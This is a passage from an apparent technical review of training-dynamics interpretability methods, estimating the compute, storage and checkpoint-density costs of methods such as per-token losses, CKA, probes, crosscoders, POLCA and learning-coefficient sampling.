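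Removing the heads from a saved checkpoint tests whether the model depends on them, but not whether they caused the signal. To test that, researchers have to prevent the heads from forming during training and see whether the signal disappears. Sivasankar's withdrawn causal claim relied on an intervention that never changed the Fourier structure, so the intervention could not show what that structure did.

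## What does each method cost?

Researchers need at least 29 control runs to show that a method's false-alarm rate is below 10 percent, and they have to apply the method to many checkpoints from each run. The amount of compute a method needs therefore partly determines whether they can test it properly.

The estimates in this section are for a language model with 100 million parameters, 100 checkpoints and an evaluation text of one million tokens. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its activations contain 768 numbers, which is typical for this size. A common rule of thumb is that running a network takes 2 operations per parameter per token (one multiplication and one addition), or 6 when also computing gradients. The time estimates are based on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. These figures are rough, so they are better for comparing methods than for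 planning a compute budget.

### Methods that only run the network

Per-token losses require one pass over the text at each checkpoint:

2 × 100 million parameters × 1 million tokens = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Each checkpoint takes two seconds to process, so all 100 take a little over three minutes. Clustering adds little computation. Comparing every pair among a million loss curves takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Storing all the distances would take a terabyte, though, so the program has to work in blocks or use a sample of tokens.

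Recording losses takes almost no compute compared with training. Wang fitted learning times to a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Training that model takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, and recording a million losses at each of 100 checkpoints would add about 0.01%. The whole study used 1,178 GPU-days for more than 110 runs, probably almost all of it on training.

Trajectory PCA requires the same forward passes. The extra arithmetic is small, but the outputs take far more storage than the losses.

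Comparing one layer at two checkpoints with CKA takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations on top of the forward passes. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints, for all 12 layers, adds less than a tenth to the computation needed for the forward passes. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of checkpoints adds 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than three times as many as the forward passes. Using 10,000 tokens instead of a million reduces all of this computation by a factor of 100, but CKA is more inflated in small samples.

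Probes take little computation. With 10,000 labelled sentences of 20 tokens each, the forward passes take 4 × 10¹³ operations per checkpoint, a fifth of the number needed to compute the losses. Training a linear probe on each layer adds less than 1 percent. Labelling the sentences takes the most effort. If a person needs ten seconds per sentence, labelling all 10,000 takes 28 hours, but the same labels work for every checkpoint. Sometimes a program can supply them, as Stockfish's formulas did for AlphaZero. In the Sokoban study, the labels depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers needed new games from every checkpoint.

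Ablation also requires only forward passes. Removing each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn and testing the network on 10,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per checkpoint. Testing all 12,090 pairs, to find components that do overlapping work, takes nearly 80 times as many. If researchers have found a cluster of tokens whose losses fell together, they can reduce the computation by testing components only on those tokens and only at the checkpoints around the drop.

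### Sampling for the learning coefficient

Estimating the learning coefficient is more expensive because the sampler takes many steps from each checkpoint and each step requires a gradient. As an illustration, suppose the sampler runs 4 independent chains of 200 steps and uses a batch of 32,768 tokens at each step. One estimate takes

6 × 100 million × 4 × 200 × 32,768 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations,

about 80 times as much as the per-token losses. All 100 checkpoints take about four and a half hours on the imaginary GPU. This is equivalent to training the network on another 2.6 billion tokens, which is about half the cost of a 5-billion-token training run but less than 1 percent of the cost of a 300-billion-token run like Pythia's.

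Published settings vary widely. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper on the two-layer language model, gives full details of its sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how much compute each choice would take on the imaginary model, as a multiple of the compute for per-token losses.

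| Settings | Chains × steps | Tokens per batch | Tokens per estimate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4 × 200 | 32,768 | 26 million | 80 |
| Two-layer language model | 20 × 200 | 102,400 | 410 million | 1,200 |
| Pythia, below 1 billion parameters | 4 × 200 | 65,536 | 52 million | 160 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters or more | 4 × 100 | 65,536 | 26 million | 80 |

Hoogland and colleagues needed about 6 GPU-hours to train the two-layer model and about 200 to estimate its coefficient at all checkpoints. Each estimate took 4,000 sampling steps, with the same batch size as in training. If they used a checkpoint every 100 steps, as in most of their analysis, the estimates took 2 million sampling steps in total, compared with 50,000 training steps. For the other random seeds, they used fewer chains and different hardware, and each run took about 1.5 hours for training and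 about 2 hours for estimation. For the regression network, they used 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

These figures don't include tuning. Researchers must choose the sampler's step size, the inverse temperature and the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. If the steps are too large, the estimate can diverge, and if they are too small, it doesn't converge before the chain ends. If the pull is too weak, the estimate can become negative. Trying every combination of five values per setting takes 125 estimates at a single checkpoint, more than the 100 needed for the whole curve. Hoogland and colleagues also checked their settings at earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

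Sampler settings don't transfer well between networks. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for their smallest model and 0.000003 for their largest. Lakkapragada tuned the sampler separately for five experiments, using 400 to 2,000 steps and step sizes that varied by a factor of 300.

There are ways to reduce the computation. Hoogland and colleagues used the same sequence of batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother without extra chains. In their regression network, batch size hardly affected the estimates within the range they tried, so smaller batches might be enough. A better sampler could also help. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true coefficient can be calculated. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight gave better estimates in the 10-million-parameter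 networks it highlights. Urdshals and colleagues used this type of sampler.

Estimating the coefficient for each component multiplies the computing required. Wang and colleagues studied a network with only 16 heads. In the imaginary model, estimates for all 144 heads on three kinds of text would take 432 times as much computing as one estimate for the whole network, or about 79 GPU-days for 100 checkpoints. Ji and colleagues instead calculated the curvature around each component directly, using only 128 short strings of brackets, but they still had to do this for 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint.

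### Crosscoders and POLCA

Methods that don't use singular learning theory can need just as many computing resources. A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint. With 16,384 features and 768-dimensional activations, each encoder and decoder pair has about 25 million weights. A crosscoder for all 100 checkpoints therefore has about 2.5 billion weights, 25 times as many as the network being studied.

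A million tokens may not contain enough examples of rare features, so suppose the crosscoder trains on 100 million. Training takes 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and running every checkpoint up to its middle layer takes another 10¹⁸. The total is about 1.6 times the compute needed for the illustrative learning-coefficient curve, and it covers only one layer. Using 32 checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues did, would reduce the total to about a third. A crosscoder trained on the output weights, like that of He and colleagues, requires no forward passes.

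Finding the directions in which the loss curves most sharply is one of the two most compute-intensive parts of POLCA. It requires repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much compute as two gradients. With 100,000 tokens and 20 multiplications per direction, finding 50 directions takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The second use of compute is measuring the slope of each token's loss along each direction. Ordinary training computes only the gradient of the average loss, and computing a separate gradient for every token takes much more compute. Forward-mode differentiation takes less, because it gives the slopes of all the tokens' losses along one direction in a single pass, with about twice the compute of an ordinary forward pass. For 50 directions and a million tokens, that is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per checkpoint, slightly more than one learning-coefficient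 estimate.

Kangaslahti and colleagues used only 5,000 tokens in their addition experiment and 12,600 in their English one. With so few tokens, finding the directions would take more computation than measuring the slopes, which fits their view that the Hessian calculation is one of the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models. Random directions take almost no computation to find. Their purest cluster in the addition experiment still contained 66 percent of the carries, but random directions miss most late breakthroughs.

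### What researchers need to store

At two bytes per number, a checkpoint of the imaginary model takes 200 megabytes, so all 100 take 20 gigabytes. The losses on a million tokens add only 2 megabytes per checkpoint. The full outputs are much larger because every token has a logit for each of perhaps 50,000 vocabulary entries:

1 million × 50,000 × 2 bytes = 100 gigabytes per checkpoint,

or 10 terabytes for the run.

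Sampling solves most of this problem. Storing the logits of 1,000 vocabulary entries at 10,000 positions takes 20 megabytes per checkpoint. Trajectory PCA depends only on how similar the checkpoints' outputs are, and a random sample of outputs usually estimates this well. Carroll and colleagues used 8,192 outputs. But a small sample may contain no examples of a rare skill.

PCA can also use every output without storing any of them for long, because PCA on 100 checkpoints requires only a 100-by-100 table of dot products. The program can run all the checkpoints on the same small batch, add that batch's contribution to the table, and delete the outputs before starting the next batch.

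Activations take up less space than outputs, but one layer's activations on a million tokens still take 1.5 gigabytes per checkpoint. For a crosscoder trained on 100 million tokens, the activations from all 100 checkpoints would take 15 terabytes, so it may be better to compute them again when needed. POLCA's gradients are too large to keep. Each token's gradient takes 200 megabytes, so a million tokens would take 200 terabytes, but the program can discard each one after recording its slopes along the chosen directions.

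### How far apart can the checkpoints be?

If a transition is shorter than the gap between checkpoints, researchers can tell which two checkpoints it falls between but not how abrupt it was. Suppose the middle 80 percent of a drop in loss takes 440 steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, there is a 56 percent chance that none falls within this period, in which case researchers can't tell whether the drop took 10 steps or 900. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, four or five fall within it, enough to show its approximate shape. Sparse checkpoints may also explain why the trajectory PCA paths of Olsson and colleagues' larger models turned so sharply.

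POLCA needs especially frequent checkpoints because it calculates credit from the slope and the movement between checkpoints. If the slope changes irregularly over a long gap, both the credit and its date are wrong. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the shortest intervals they could manage. For the 10,000-step addition run, they report an interval of 20 steps in the text and 5 in their list of settings, which means 500 or 2,000 checkpoints. For English, the interval was 200 steps.

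Logarithmic spacing puts more checkpoints early in training, when networks usually change fastest. If 100 checkpoints cover steps 1 to 100,000, each comes at a step number about 12 percent higher than the last. The gap is about 120 steps near step 1,000 but 6,000 steps near step 50,000, so the timing of a late transition is less precise than with even spacing.

Researchers can analyse only some of the checkpoints they save. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of their language model, one every 10 steps, and used every tenth checkpoint for most of their analysis. If a signal changes once and stays changed, researchers can test the middle checkpoint, keep the half of the run that contains the change, and repeat. For a run with 100 checkpoints, this takes about 7 measurements instead of 100. This method doesn't work for finding unknown events or for tracking a signal that rises and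 falls.

Researchers can also repeat a short part of training and save checkpoints more often. Repeating 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run takes 1 percent of the original training compute. To do this accurately, they need the original order of the data and the training algorithm's internal state. For Adam, that state contains two extra numbers per weight, so saving it roughly triples the size of a checkpoint.

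### Larger models and public checkpoints

Urdshals and colleagues report that one estimate for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. By the rule of thumb, the estimate requires 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the GPU ran at about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to the speed assumed here. Estimates for all 154 public checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours.

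They checked their estimates against how far each model could be compressed. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient. This is good evidence that the estimate reflects some overall property of a large model, but weak evidence that it can detect mechanisms, because both quantities rise during training.

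They used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the estimate rose smoothly over these steps, so it showed no obvious stage boundaries. Induction heads had probably mostly formed by step 2,000. Ji and colleagues cite an even larger application, to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores another model's answers), but they found standard sampling settings unreliable even at one billion parameters.

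Pythia is the most convenient public collection for this research. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same data in the same order. But after step 1,000, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. Only one, at step 2,000, falls in the period when in-context learning improved abruptly in the models Olsson and colleagues studied.

Researchers have also used public checkpoints from the OLMo, OLMo 2 and BLOOM families. The early OLMo collections may start too late to show induction heads forming. Olmo 3 also has checkpoints from reinforcement learning, which Ravulapalli and Chadha used to test probes.

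The operation counts in the final table cover all 100 checkpoints of the imaginary model but exclude tuning and repeated runs. Methods that need no labels to produce a signal still require someone to interpret it.

| Method | Main expense | Operations | Labels needed | Checkpoint density | Largest model tried (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token losses | Forward passes | 2 × 10¹⁶ | No | Several within a drop | 6 billion |
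| Trajectory PCA | Storing outputs | 2 × 10¹⁶ | No | Several within a bend | 13 billion |
| CKA | Comparing pairs of checkpoints | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁶ | No | At least one on each side of a change | 8 billion |
| Probes | Labelling examples | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Yes, for each property | Depends on the precision needed | 7 billion |
| Crosscoders | Computing activations and training the dictionary | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | No | 3 to 32 checkpoints in published work | 6.9 billion |
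| POLCA | Curvature and per-token slopes | 2 × 10¹⁸ | No | Every 5 to 200 steps in published work | 40 million |
| Learning coefficient | Sampling with gradients | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | No | Enough to show plateaus | 9 billion |
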